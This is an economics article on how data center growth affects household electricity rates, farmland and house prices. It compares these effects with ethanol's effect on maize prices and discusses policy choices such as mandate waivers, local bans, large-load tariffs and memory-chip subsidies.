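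EPRI's data end in 2024, before PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. The study therefore includes none of the billions of dollars that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centers in the recent auctions.

Rate regulation adds further delay. A utility usually spends money first and then asks regulators for permission to raise its rates, so households may not pay for a new power line until well after it opens. The benefits can also reach households late, because the utility may keep the extra revenue from sales to a data center until regulators next set its rates.

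### Who pays the added cost

Households can pay more even when the average rate falls, because regulators set different rates for households, businesses and large industrial users. Suppose the utility with an average rate of 12 cents gains a data center that uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours and adds $70 million to its costs. The overall average falls to 11.5 cents. But if the utility charges the data center 6 cents, it collects only $60 million. The other customers pay the remaining $10 million, and their average rate rises to 12.1 cents. They benefit only if the data center pays more than the cost it adds.

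The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that utilities have reason to offer discounts to data centers. Utilities compete with one another for data centers, but their household customers can't buy from anyone else, so a utility can give a technology company a low price and recover the difference from the public.

Watten and colleagues found little sign in state averages that households were subsidizing business customers. Household rates tended to be lower when commercial and industrial customers used more power. This is again a correlation, and a state average can hide such a subsidy at a single utility. But if large hidden subsidies had been common before 2025, household rates would probably have risen with business demand.

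### Rates in 2025 and 2026

The national average retail electricity price rose 2.5 percent in 2025 after adjusting for inflation, according to Storrow (2026) in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. Pennsylvania and Ohio, both in PJM, had some of the largest increases. Storrow wrote that the year might mark a turning point at which data centers began to outgrow some regional grids.

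National household rates then rose more slowly, and in September 2026 they were only 0.7 percent higher than a year earlier, an increase well below general inflation. Data centers kept growing during that time, so anyone who attributes the whole 2025 increase to them would have to explain the slowdown. Regulatory delay may be part of the reason, and falling costs elsewhere may have offset some of the data centers' effect.

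Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes recent increases to several causes, including volatile gas prices, spending on wires, and storm and wildfire costs. It finds that load growth was still associated with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centers were already raising prices in PJM. Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), updated in July, extends the laboratory's data through 2025 and analyzes the varied effects of load growth separately. The added year includes only about seven months of PJM's higher capacity prices.

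### Faster growth and limited supply

Watten and colleagues warned that supply limits could reverse their result. Gas turbines have long waiting lists, transformers are scarce, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and federal approvals for wind and solar projects have stalled. Each makes new power more expensive and may push its cost above the average. They also cautioned that the past decade's data centers were small compared with those now planned.

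*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models much faster growth, assuming that all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, with a total capacity of 38.9 gigawatts, would be running by 2030. Demand in the state without them ranges from about 35 to 85 gigawatts. With 2023 weather, modeled household costs from May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 9 percent of the current national average rate. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and charges for transmission lines caused the rest.

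The result depends on where companies can build power plants and on how the state divides the cost of lines:

| Case, with 2023 weather | Increase for households, cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing gas plant sites | 1.64 |
| New gas plants also beside the data centers | 0.92 |
| New gas plants only at existing sites, and data centers left out of transmission cost sharing | 1.87 |

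Texas is unlikely to get all of these projects, but in the model, a quarter of the announced load would still cause 60 percent of the wholesale price increase.

A cheaper supply of new power could prevent much of this, as Watten and colleagues expect over the long run. But *AI for AI* (2026), which also models the Texas market, finds that a large power plant owner may stop investing while data centers are still arriving, because each new plant lowers the price the owner earns on all its others. It finds that the average wholesale price would roughly double within a decade without any new supply. The model doesn't include the savings from spreading fixed costs, so this is not an estimate of household rates.

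### Data centers that never open

Fixed costs can also raise household rates. The utility in the earlier example sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 12 cents each. It expects new data centers to use another 2 billion and builds lines and substations that cost $100 million a year. If all of the data centers open, and power still costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average rate falls to 11.5 cents. If only half of the expected demand appears, the rate rises to 12.2 cents, and if none does, it rises to 13 cents. The utility needs about five eighths of the forecast demand to keep the rate at 12 cents.

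Economists call the cost of equipment stranded when the customers who were supposed to pay for it never come. Regulators can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent unwisely, but they usually judge a decision by what the utility could have known at the time. A forecast that most of the industry shared will look reasonable, so other customers may pay for the equipment for decades.

Independent companies bear the loss on unneeded power plants they own if no contract guarantees their income, and the surplus power lowers wholesale prices. Households in a competitive market could therefore benefit from unneeded power plants, even if they lose money on unneeded lines.

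Minimum payments can move some of the risk to the data centers. Virginia will require such payments from January 2027, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia’s New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. They protect other customers only if the developer has signed a contract and can pay, so they can't help when a utility builds for data centers that appear only in its forecast.

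## Land prices near data centers and on farms

Household electricity rates can take years to reflect a new data center, but land prices can change before construction starts because buyers pay for the income a parcel may produce later. Land also can't be moved, so news that a county will allow a data center can multiply the price of one field and leave the price of the next unchanged.

### How expected income sets the price

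Henderson and Gloy (2008), in *The Impact of Ethanol Plants on Cropland Values in the Great Plains*, used a standard formula that adds up the income buyers expect from the land, counting later years for less. If the income is the same every year, this reduces to

land value = yearly income / discount rate.

Suppose a new ethanol plant pays nearby farmers 12.5 cents more per bushel of maize, the average premium that Henderson and Gloy cite for 12 plants. At 150 bushels per acre, an acre earns $18.75 more a year. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the premium adds $469 to the value of an acre if buyers expect it to last forever, but only $52 if they expect it to last three years. If the plant is certain to open in two years and buyers expect the premium to be permanent, an acre is worth $433 more today.

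Land prices can also rise by a larger percentage than crop prices. American cropland rented for about $89 an acre in 2007. Suppose an acre produces $450 of maize at $3.00 a bushel, and all costs except land total $361. If the maize price rises 20 percent and the other costs stay the same, the income left for the land doubles from $89 to $179. The land's value also doubles if buyers expect the higher price to last. By contrast, when memory chips become more expensive, the percentage increase shrinks at each step toward the consumer who buys a laptop.

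### Farmland near ethanol plants

Ethanol can raise the value of farmland in two ways. It makes maize more expensive everywhere, and it gives farmers near an ethanol plant a buyer they can deliver to at low cost. Most studies compare land near plants with land farther away, so they measure only the local effect.

Henderson and Gloy used cropland values reported by 219 agricultural bankers in and around the Great Plains. For each quarter from mid-2006 to mid-2007, they compared values by distance from the nearest ethanol plant, allowing for farm income, nearby cities and scenery. In the second quarter of 2007, unirrigated land was worth $2.14 less per acre for each mile from the plant. At 50 miles, the difference was $107 per acre, or 8.2 percent of the average value.

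The paper then runs the formula backward to check whether buyers were overpaying. At 90 bushels per acre and a 4 percent discount rate, $2.14 corresponds to about a tenth of a cent per bushel per mile. Trucking costs more than twice that, so savings on transport could easily justify the higher land values.

The weakness of this comparison is that companies prefer to build ethanol plants where maize is plentiful, and land there might be valuable or rising in value anyway. In the year to early 2007, cropland values rose 17.4 percent in Nebraska and 5.7 percent in Oklahoma. Nebraska had 13 ethanol plants and Oklahoma had none, but Nebraska also grew far more maize, so its cropland stood to gain more from a higher national maize price.

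*The Impact of Ethanol Plants on Surrounding Farmland Values* (Blomendahl, Perrin and Johnson, 2011) used sales records instead of bankers' opinions. It examined 961 sales near two plants in northeastern Nebraska between 2004 and 2008 and found no sign that land closer to a plant sold for more. An earlier summary, *Has the Ethanol Industry Impacted Nebraska Land Values?* (Blomendahl and Johnson, 2009), suggested that distance had become less important because farmers had switched to larger trucks.

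The two results conflict less than they seem to. The average parcel in the Nebraska study was only about 21 miles from a plant. At $2.14 per mile, that distance would lower its value by about $44, or 2 percent of the average sale price. Prices ranged from $313 to $6,800 an acre, so an effect of that size would be hard to detect.

Towe and Tra (2013), in *Vegetable Spirits and Energy Policy*, dealt more directly with the choice of sites. They matched parcels near new plants with similar parcels that had no new plant nearby, and compared how their values changed between 2001 and 2007. New plants had no effect on nearby land values before the 2005 fuel mandate, but a significant effect afterward. A later review reports an increase of 15 to 28 percent.

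If companies had just been choosing places where land was already gaining value, the plants built before 2005 should have shown an effect too. The lack of one is good evidence against that explanation, but it is not conclusive, because companies may have chosen sites differently once the mandate gave them a larger market. The lower end of the estimated increase is plausible. The $469 in the earlier example is about 17 percent of the average American cropland value in 2007, which was $2,700. An increase of 28 percent would require a permanent premium of about 20 cents a bushel, slightly more than any of the 12 plants paid.

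### Farmland across the Midwest

In an *Applied Economic Perspectives and Policy* study, Hoanh Le and Oscar Galvez-Soriano compared counties whose soil suits maize with counties whose soil doesn't, to capture the effect of the national maize price as well. According to South Dakota State University's *How did the ethanol boom of the 2000s impact farm values* (2026), farmland in the counties with suitable soil gained an extra $1,147 an acre after 2005, or 44 percent of its value before the boom.

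*Impact of the Renewable Fuel Standard on Midwest Farmland Values* (Le and Galvez-Soriano, 2024), a preliminary version, describes the design. It uses data on 1,048 counties in 12 states from the farm censuses of 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017. The comparison group is the 10% of counties with the poorest soil. The estimated effect in this version is $988 an acre. It appears in 2012 and 2017 but not in 2007, although maize had become expensive in late 2006. Buyers may have waited to see whether the high prices would last.

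The result depends on what would have happened to the better land without ethanol. In the 2024 version, the better land's average value rose from $1,670 an acre before the mandate to $3,920 afterward, while the poorer land's rose from $820 to $1,700. The table compares two assumptions, using these averages without further adjustment.

| Without ethanol, better land would have gained | Value without ethanol | Effect per acre | Price effect |
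|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of dollars as poorer land | $2,550 | $1,370 | 54% |
| The same percentage as poorer land | $3,460 | $460 | 13% |

Le and Galvez-Soriano found similar trends in the two groups before the mandate, but only two of the five censuses came before it. They also measured the effect in dollars, and interest rates fell after 2008. If a lower discount rate raises all land values by the same percentage, fertile land gains more dollars, and their method counts the difference as an effect of ethanol. But poorer land probably gained something from ethanol too, through the prices of wheat and other crops, which would make the estimate too low. The direction of the effect is convincing, but 44 percent is a rough figure. Like most estimates for maize, it doesn't separate the effect of the mandate from the effects of expensive oil and the switch away from MTBE.

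### What the price of a data center site includes

Two land sales in northern Virginia set records in the fall of 2025. Amazon paid $700 million for a site in Bristow, and an affiliate of the investor SDC Capital Partners paid $615 million for one in Leesburg. CoStar News' *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges* (2025) confirmed both sales from public records. The 97-acre Leesburg site sold for about $6.3 million an acre. The seller had bought it for $57 million, according to Connect CRE's *JK Holdings Sells Leesburg Land to Data Center Investor for $615M*.

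The land in Bristow sold for about $3.7 million an acre. The homebuilder Stanley Martin had assembled the whole property for $51.3 million in 2021 and 2022, according to Commercial Observer's *Amazon Spends $700M on Empty Land in NoVA Primed for Data Centers*. Stanley Martin's price was about $190,000 an acre for 270 acres, so the price per acre rose almost twentyfold in three or four years.

But between buying the land and selling it to Amazon, Stanley Martin had persuaded the county to allow up to 3.5 million square feet of data centers and three electrical substations there, according to The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025). Opponents then fought the approval in court until September 2025. As with biofuels and the rice export bans, the price increase probably required both the demand for data centers and the permission to build them.

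A site can also lose its permission for data centers. Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) reported that courts had voided the zoning for a huge data center district in the same county after a dispute over newspaper notices. Compass Datacenters then abandoned its plans for more than 800 acres there.

Reports of record sales leave out the sites that fail to get permission for a data center. Suppose that land is worth $20,000 an acre as farmland and $3 million with permission. If ten parcels of equal size each have a one in ten chance of getting it, each is worth about $318,000 an acre. When one of them gets permission, its price rises more than ninefold and the other nine fall to $20,000 an acre, so the ten together are worth the same as before.

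The price per acre also depends on which acres are counted. An earlier buyer in Loudoun County paid $82.5 million for 280 acres, about half of them buildable. Mission Critical's *JLL Completes 280-Acre Land Sale At Washington Dulles Gateway* gave the price as $589,000 per usable acre, which is about $295,000 per acre for the whole site. Outside the established centers, much of the evidence consists of offers. GlobeSt's *Some farmers are rejecting massive data center buyouts* (2026) described farmers turning down as much as $120,000 an acre. A refused offer doesn't establish a market price, and the amount may depend on permits or power that the developer hopes to get.

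Access to power may account for much of what buyers pay. Suppose two 100-acre sites are similar, but one can connect to the grid in 2027 and the other in 2030. If opening a year earlier is worth $100 million to a data center company, it will pay up to $300 million more for the first site, or $3 million an acre. The record prices may therefore reflect a shortage of grid connections more than a shortage of land. Adding this price increase to AI's effect on electricity could count the same shortage twice.

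There appears to be no careful estimate of how much of the rise in industrial land prices is due to AI. About 22 percent of the real estate agents surveyed for the National Association of Realtors' *Is there a data center effect on real estate* thought a nearby data center had raised commercial property values by more than 10 percent. But agents can't easily tell what the same properties would have sold for without the data center.

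### How much farmland data centers use

Ethanol raised the return on nearly all maize land because farmers almost everywhere could sell their maize at the higher price. A data center company bids for only a few sites, so a farmer 200 miles away gains nothing from its purchase.

Data centers would take up little cropland even under a deliberately high guess of 200 acres each, which is far more than a typical single building needs. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes a dataset that includes about 1,500 American data centers, which at that size would occupy 300,000 acres. That is equal to about 0.13 percent of the roughly 230 million acres of cropland in the Midwestern counties that Le and Galvez-Soriano study.

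The effect on food prices would be correspondingly small. Breakthrough Journal's *Biofuel Policy Is Failing Consumers and the Climate* gives figures that imply American farmers grow maize on 80 to 110 million acres. Losing 300,000 acres would remove about 0.3 percent of the crop, or 0.05 percent of the world's calories from staples. Using Berry and colleagues' elasticities, staple prices would rise by about 0.3 percent, compared with 20 to 30 percent for ethanol. Losing even ten times as many acres would raise prices much less than ethanol did.

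Data centers can still distort average land values. If 1 percent of a county's farmland gains $100,000 an acre because developers might want it, the county's average rises by $1,000 an acre. That is close to the estimated effect of ethanol, even though the other 99 percent of the land has gained nothing. Farmers report what their land would sell for in the farm census, so hopes of a data center could affect the official figures.

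Sellers may also raise land prices elsewhere by buying property there. American tax law lets them postpone tax on their gains if they put the money into other investment property within a set time. One seller of Loudoun farmland bought 11 properties in six states, according to GlobeSt's *Data center deals are gaining ground in the 1031 exchange landscape* (2026). The broker expected to handle more than $200 million of such sales in 2026. That amount could affect prices in a small town but is negligible nationally. By comparison, ethanol's estimated effect of $1,147 an acre comes to more than $300 billion across all the farmland in the better Midwestern counties.

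### House prices and the choice of comparison

Studies of data centers and home prices conflict, partly because they use different comparison groups. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) describes a comparison of northern Virginia sales in a single year. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a preliminary comparison of homes at different distances in Loudoun County. Liu's *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (2026), a Princeton student thesis, follows prices in Virginia and Texas before and after data centers were completed. Schlauch and Greenhill's *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values* (2026) follows prices across the country from the time data centers were announced. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, whose work Brookings summarized, studied whole local labor markets.

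| Study | Homes | Comparison | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | Nearer to data centers | Farther away | Higher |
| Loudoun County | Within 0.5 miles | 0.5 to 1.5 miles away | −2.8% |
| Liu | Within 1.5 miles | 5 to 10 miles away | About zero on average; −1.3 to −1.8% near larger ones |
| Schlauch and Greenhill | Within 1 mile of large ones | Similar areas near data centers announced later | −7.2% |
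| Brookings | Labor markets with a large data center | Labor markets where companies canceled one | +2 to +5% |

The George Mason result is weak evidence of cause and effect. Data center developers and home buyers both favor places with good roads, reliable utilities and nearby jobs, so homes near data centers might have been expensive anyway.

The other results may be more compatible than they look. Suppose a data center brings jobs that raise home prices across the county by 3 percent, while its noise and appearance lower the value of the nearest homes by 7 percent. Comparing near and distant homes within the county gives −7 percent. Comparing the nearest homes with similar ones in another state gives about −4 percent, and comparing whole counties gives almost +3 percent.

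Nearby properties also make a poor comparison group if the data center affects their prices too. In Loudoun County, the comparison homes were as little as half a mile away. If the nearest homes lost 7 percent of their value and the comparison homes lost 4.3 percent, the study would measure a loss of only 2.8 percent relative to the comparison homes. Schlauch and Greenhill largely avoid this problem by using areas near data centers that companies announced later as the comparison group. Their estimate could still be too small if buyers in those areas had already heard rumors of the data centers.

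Timing can explain some of the remaining differences. Schlauch and Greenhill found that before 2021 home prices mostly fell when a data center began operating, but for more recent projects almost all of the drop came at the announcement. A study that starts at completion would miss that earlier drop. This might be why Liu found smaller losses. It might also be why Realtor.com, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, found only a 1 percent rise that disappeared by the second year.

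The evidence for increases across whole counties is weaker. Bahar and Wright had only 52 canceled projects for comparison, and companies may have canceled them because of local opposition or a lack of power, either of which could be related to home prices. Alvarez and colleagues also found higher county house prices, using the same fiber and college measures as for electricity. In one version, having a data center added 77 percentage points to the growth in house prices between 1995 and 2020, when the average county's index rose 109 percent. An effect that large suggests the method partly measures the general success of well-connected cities and college towns. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only within the same state, the effect on house prices shrank by about a quarter, and the effect on electricity prices almost disappeared.

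Homes near data centers can also gain value as future data center sites. A developer offered the owners of about 150 homes in Ashburn, Virginia, $4.4 million an acre for their 130-acre neighborhood, or about $3.8 million per home, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*. Buyers elsewhere in the county who think their street might be next will pay more for a house beside a data center, even if they hate the noise.

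## Decisions for which an attribution figure is the wrong number

An attribution figure helps explain how a price reached its present level. Someone deciding whether to suspend a fuel law, refuse a building permit or subsidize a factory needs to know how much that decision would change the price, which can be very different. During the 2012 drought, results from one economic model implied that ethanol had almost tripled the price of maize, but that suspending the ethanol mandate would lower the price by only 7 percent.

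### Suspending a fuel mandate

The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the required volumes for a year if meeting them would severely damage the economy or environment of the country or part of it. In April 2008, Governor Rick Perry of Texas asked the agency to halve the mandate for ethanol made from grain. He argued that expensive maize was hurting the state's livestock industry and raising food prices.

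Texas argued that prices always have many causes, so Congress must have meant to allow a waiver whenever the mandate contributed significantly to severe harm. EPA answered in its decision (Federal Register, 2008) that the mandate itself had to cause the severe harm. Under Texas's reading, EPA could suspend the mandate whenever high maize prices caused severe harm and the mandate was a significant cause of those prices, even if the harm due to the mandate was small. EPA also wanted a high degree of confidence that the harm would occur.

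To estimate what a waiver would do, EPA used a model from Iowa State University. The model simulated the coming crop year about 1,000 times, with and without the mandate, using randomly drawn harvests, export demand and oil prices. In 76 percent of the simulations, fuel companies wanted more ethanol than the law required, so a waiver changed nothing. In the other 24 percent, mostly years with low oil prices and a poor harvest, a waiver lowered the price of maize by an average of 30 cents a bushel. The average reduction across all the simulations was 7 cents, on a price of about $6, and the largest was $1.38.

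Other models gave larger effects. One from Texas A&M University put the average at 34 cents, and Thomas Elam, the economist who had attacked the White House's 3 percent figure, put it at $1.05. EPA had good reason to distrust Elam's estimate. His model predicted that companies would use more ethanol than the law required, so halving the mandate should not have reduced production. Yet the model also predicted that halving it would cut production by 2.1 billion gallons. The low price of compliance credits, less than 3 cents per gallon in July 2008, also supported EPA's position.

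EPA refused the request in August. Perry replied that it defied common sense to say the mandate was "not affecting food prices", Automotive Fleet reported. EPA had concluded that the mandate would probably not affect food prices in the coming year, but this was not a finding about ethanol as a whole. With oil at around $125 a barrel, companies would have wanted ethanol even without the mandate.

Four years later, a severe drought ruined much of the maize crop, and the governors of ten states asked for a waiver, which EPA again refused. According to the Federal Register (2012), EPA ran an updated version of the model and found that a waiver would have no effect in 89 percent of the simulations. In the other 11 percent, it would lower the maize price by an average of 58 cents. The average reduction across all simulations was again 7 cents, now on a price of about $8, and would save the average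 household $2.59 a year on food.

Part of the reason was that most refiners had switched to making gasoline that meets octane standards only after it is blended with ethanol, and they couldn't easily switch back within a year. Companies also had unused credits from earlier years for at least 2 billion gallons, which they could use in place of ethanol, so the mandate was less demanding than it looked.

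Babcock (2012), in *Updated Assessment of the Drought's Impacts on Crop Prices and Biofuel Production*, had used a similar model that August to compare several possible policies:

| Policy | Average maize price | Change from the actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate with leftover credits (the actual rules) | $7.82 | – |
| Mandate without leftover credits | $9.73 | +$1.91 |
| No mandate | $7.24 | −$0.58 |
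| No ethanol use in the United States | $2.67 | −$5.15 |

The last row is an extreme case and the estimate could be far off, but even half that effect would be more than four times the effect of a waiver. Babcock pointed out that the government could not ban ethanol. A waiver was its only tool, so 58 cents was the relevant number.

His 58 cents is an average over all simulations, while EPA's 58 cents applies only when the mandate binds, so the match is a coincidence. EPA's average was probably lower mainly because the agency assumed refiners could hardly reduce their use of ethanol. Wallace Tyner, quoted in Purdue University's *Corn ethanol waiver's effect on corn prices uncertain*, estimated that if refiners had some flexibility, a small waiver could lower the corn price by about 47 cents and a large one by as much as $1.30. The dispute was therefore largely about how flexible refiners were,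 and a better estimate of ethanol's share of the price increase would not have settled it.

One could argue that EPA should have granted the waivers just in case, since suspending the mandate would do no harm if it didn't bind and would give livestock farmers some relief if it did. EPA said in 2008 that a waiver might disrupt the growth in renewable fuel that Congress wanted, without any clear benefit. This is a judgment about the purpose of the law, and someone who cared more about feed prices could reasonably disagree.

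The one-year limit also made waivers weak. The energy research group EPRINC found that a waiver of six months to a year would have little effect, since companies would keep blending ethanol to prepare for later requirements. A waiver of two or three years would probably lower maize prices. Even if companies had built many of their distilleries because of the mandate, they would keep running them without it as long as the distilleries covered their operating costs. The mandate could therefore have had a large effect on maize prices over a decade, even though suspending it for a year would have had almost none.

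### Refusing to let data centers build

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the technology industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 percent of voters opposed the data centers. Electricity bills were a leading complaint, along with pollution and the use of water and land.

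A voter worried about bills needs to know how much the local electricity rate would change if the town turned the data center away. The public debate has instead been about past increases. Mahoney, for example, wrote that data centers had contributed to "skyrocketing utility prices nationwide", although the average household rate had barely risen in the year to September. Even a correct national figure wouldn't answer the voter's question, because a company that can't build in one town may build in a neighboring town on the same grid.

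Zhou and colleagues modeled this for Texas by placing the same 5 gigawatts of data centers at six different sites. Assuming companies coordinated the building of new plants and lines, wholesale prices across the state rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour, depending on the site. For a household that uses 12 megawatt-hours a year and pays the full increase, that adds about $49 to $55 a year, and moving the data centers from one site to another changes this by at most $6. A local ban spares the household most of the increase only if it stops the project entirely or pushes it off the Texas grid.

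The choice of site matters much more for local reliability. Without new infrastructure, the grid would fall short of demand by 25 to 140 gigawatt-hours in a season if the data centers were at Houston, Austin or either of two other sites. The shortfall would be 5,600 gigawatt-hours at Abilene and 18,700 at Childress. Refusing the project in Childress could therefore avoid a lot of expensive construction, while refusing it in Houston might push it to a site with a much larger shortfall.

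A county that bans data centers can still pay for power lines that serve them elsewhere. Brown (2026), in *Maryland Lawmakers Urge Federal Regulators to Stop Shifting Data Center Costs*, reported that the lawmakers wanted regulators to block $1.6 billion in projected transmission costs driven by AI infrastructure. Towns have a better case for a ban when they want to avoid noise, heavy local water use or the loss of farmland, since a ban does prevent these.

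A statewide pause is more likely to affect electricity prices. New York became the first state to impose one in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped issuing certain environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. She expected the pause to last about a year, but the order has no fixed end date and runs until the state finishes an environmental review, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). New York has its own grid operator, so a project that leaves the state also leaves New York's electricity market, although it may raise prices in a neighboring one.

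The pause does not necessarily remove all of the planned demand. Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, but they often file several requests for a single project. If, for example, companies would have built 2 gigawatts and the pause delays the opening from 2029 to 2030, the pause hardly changes bills in 2026. In 2029, it saves customers whatever those 2 gigawatts would have added to their bills.

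Other states may follow. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted 14 legislatures with bills to restrict data centers, and Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that the governor vetoed. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, called during the campaign for a pause until the legislature could act (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A pause leaves existing data centers running, as Rosegrant's freeze did with existing ethanol plants, so the price effect of all data centers overstates what a pause can save.

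### Charging large users for what they add

Governments can also let data centers connect but make them pay more of the cost. The usual tool is a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms that a utility applies to very large customers. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 new tariffs since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. Typical terms include minimum monthly payments, fees for leaving early, contracts of more than ten years and contributions to the cost of new lines. Some of these terms guard against stranded costs and discourage speculative requests. Martucci (2026) reported in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that support for discouraging such requests is growing across the country.

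To set such a tariff, regulators need the cost that a new customer will add to the system. Consumer groups often cite past increases instead. Writing for an Illinois consumer group in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, Chilsen (2026) said that data centers had cost consumers $29.4 billion in recent capacity auctions, which is the total from PJM's market monitor. That total would be a poor basis for a new customer's bill, because much of it is for data centers that may never open, and much of the money went to existing power plants whose costs hadn't changed.

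In an invented example, a region needs 100 gigawatts of capacity and pays plants $40 million per gigawatt each year, or $4 billion in total. Data centers add 5 gigawatts of demand, which raises the price to $60 million and the total to $6.3 billion. An attribution would assign the whole $2.3 billion increase to the data centers. They pay $300 million of it, and everyone else pays $2 billion more. But new plants for the data centers would cost only $100 million per gigawatt each year, or $500 million in total. If the data centers paid for those plants and they opened in time, the price would stay at $40 million and other customers would pay nothing extra.

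If a regulator charged the data centers $2.3 billion, they would pay more than four times the cost of serving them, but charging them only the market price would leave everyone else $2 billion worse off.

PJM proposed something similar in August 2026. New customers of 50 megawatts or more could bring their own capacity. From June 2027, those that didn't would have to cut their power use when the grid was under stress, and PJM would stop buying capacity for them. The plan needs federal approval and a lot of help from the states. *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026) says the region's newly elected leaders will help write the rules for these power cuts.

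Technology companies have also promised to cover their own power costs, including in a commitment called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Jacobs (2026), in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, dismissed assurances that consumers won't pay for data centers as "words, not promises" and added that no single politician or agency has the authority to keep all of these costs off household bills. Other customers can end up paying more even if the companies are sincere. In the example, they pay $2 billion more even though the data centers pay their own capacity bill in full.

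Some studies compare what data centers pay with what they cost to serve, which is the right comparison for setting a tariff. Beer and colleagues cite earlier work by their own firm, E3, on Amazon data centers in four utility territories, where the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. They also cite an E3 study for Virginia's legislature that found no evidence of households subsidizing data centers. The data center industry paid for Beer and colleagues' review, and such results depend on how a study divides the cost of shared lines and whether it counts higher market prices for everyone else.

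### Responding to expensive memory

Governments could respond to rising memory chip (DRAM) prices with subsidies, changes to export controls, antitrust cases or higher interest rates. Knowing AI's share of the price increase wouldn't settle any of these decisions.

Whether to subsidize a new memory factory depends on the price of memory when the factory opens, probably three to five years later. Suppose the factory breaks even at a price index of 150, and the index is now 450. If other new factories bring the index down to 120 by 2030, the government will have helped to build a plant that loses money. If the index is still at 300, the plant will be very profitable, and the company would probably have built it anyway. The three largest manufacturers already earn enormous amounts of cash, so a lack of money is unlikely to be limiting them. A government might still want a domestic factory in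 case of war or a trade dispute, but that has little to do with the current price.

Loosening American export controls on chipmaking equipment might make memory cheaper later, even though the controls don't explain the timing of the price rise. A policy change can ease a shortage that the old policy did little to cause. To decide whether to loosen the controls, a government would need to know how much extra memory this would bring and when, and weigh that against the security reasons for keeping them.

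An antitrust court needs the price that memory would have reached if the manufacturers had competed, however large AI's own effect was.

Central banks have to look ahead because higher interest rates take a year or more to have much of their effect. Goldman Sachs expected AI's contribution to core inflation to shrink from 0.45 percentage points to 0.1 by the end of 2027. A rate increase meant to offset the 0.45 points would therefore have most of its effect after most of that contribution had faded, and it would make new memory factories more expensive to finance. The Federal Reserve would have a better reason to raise rates if AI investment were raising wages and prices across the economy, but then it would need a forecast of total spending and inflation, not an estimate of AI's past contribution.

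### Transfers, losses and benefits

Even a correct estimate of the price effect can give a misleading idea of the harm, because sellers receive what buyers pay. Suppose farmers sell 10 billion bushels of maize at $4 a bushel. Ethanol companies then buy 1 billion bushels, and the price rises to $5. Farmers now grow 10.5 billion bushels, and the original buyers get 9.5 billion.

Those buyers pay $9.5 billion more for the maize they still buy. They also lose about $0.25 billion because they no longer buy half a billion bushels they would have bought at $4. About 97 percent of their loss is therefore a transfer to farmers. Reporting the whole $9.75 billion as a cost to society would ignore what the farmers gained.

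*The impact of the U.S. Renewable Fuel Standard* (O'Malley and Searle, 2021) estimated that the mandate had raised maize prices by 12 percent and increased corn farmers' revenue by $5.9 billion in 2019, while livestock farmers paid more for feed. Similarly, about half of the extra payments to generators in the revised Dallas Fed model were transfers to existing plants. Tyner put the drought's damage in the tens of billions of dollars and said of a waiver, "The EPA cannot change the loss. It can only potentially redistribute it."

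Transfers can still do great harm. A family that spends half its income on grain may go hungry when the price rises, and the farmers' higher profits don't compensate it. A country that imports maize or memory chips also loses as a whole, since the sellers who gain are abroad.

Another mistake is to leave out the benefits of the new use. In the maize example, each bushel that goes to ethanol would otherwise have provided about $4.50 of value on average, either to the buyers who gave it up or through other uses of the resources that farmers spent growing extra maize. If the fuel from a bushel is worth $6 after the cost of converting the maize, society gains $1.5 billion. If it is worth only $3.50, and companies buy the maize because a law requires them to, society loses $1 billion. The price effect is 25 percent in both cases.

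EPA estimated in 2008 that, when the mandate was binding, a waiver would have saved the average household about $17 a year on food but raised the price of fuel by about 1 cent a gallon. Americans were burning roughly 140 billion gallons of gasoline a year, or nearly 1,200 gallons per household, so the extra fuel cost would have been about $12, leaving a net saving of only about $5. This is imprecise because the 1 cent is rounded and businesses buy some of the gasoline.

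The benefits of AI computing are harder to measure. Companies that pay high prices for chips and power presumably expect to earn the money back, which suggests that the computing is valuable to someone. But these companies can be wrong, and if nobody wants the services, the chips and power will have been wasted.

### When a rough figure is good enough

People paying higher prices can't wait for economists to agree. Roberts and Schlenker published their estimate in 2013, too late to help families who struggled to afford food in 2008. EPA's own analysis of how much ethanol the mandate was responsible for came out in January 2025, 17 years after Congress enlarged it. Insisting on precise evidence before acting also favors those who gain from the current situation, and they sometimes hold the best data, as memory manufacturers do.

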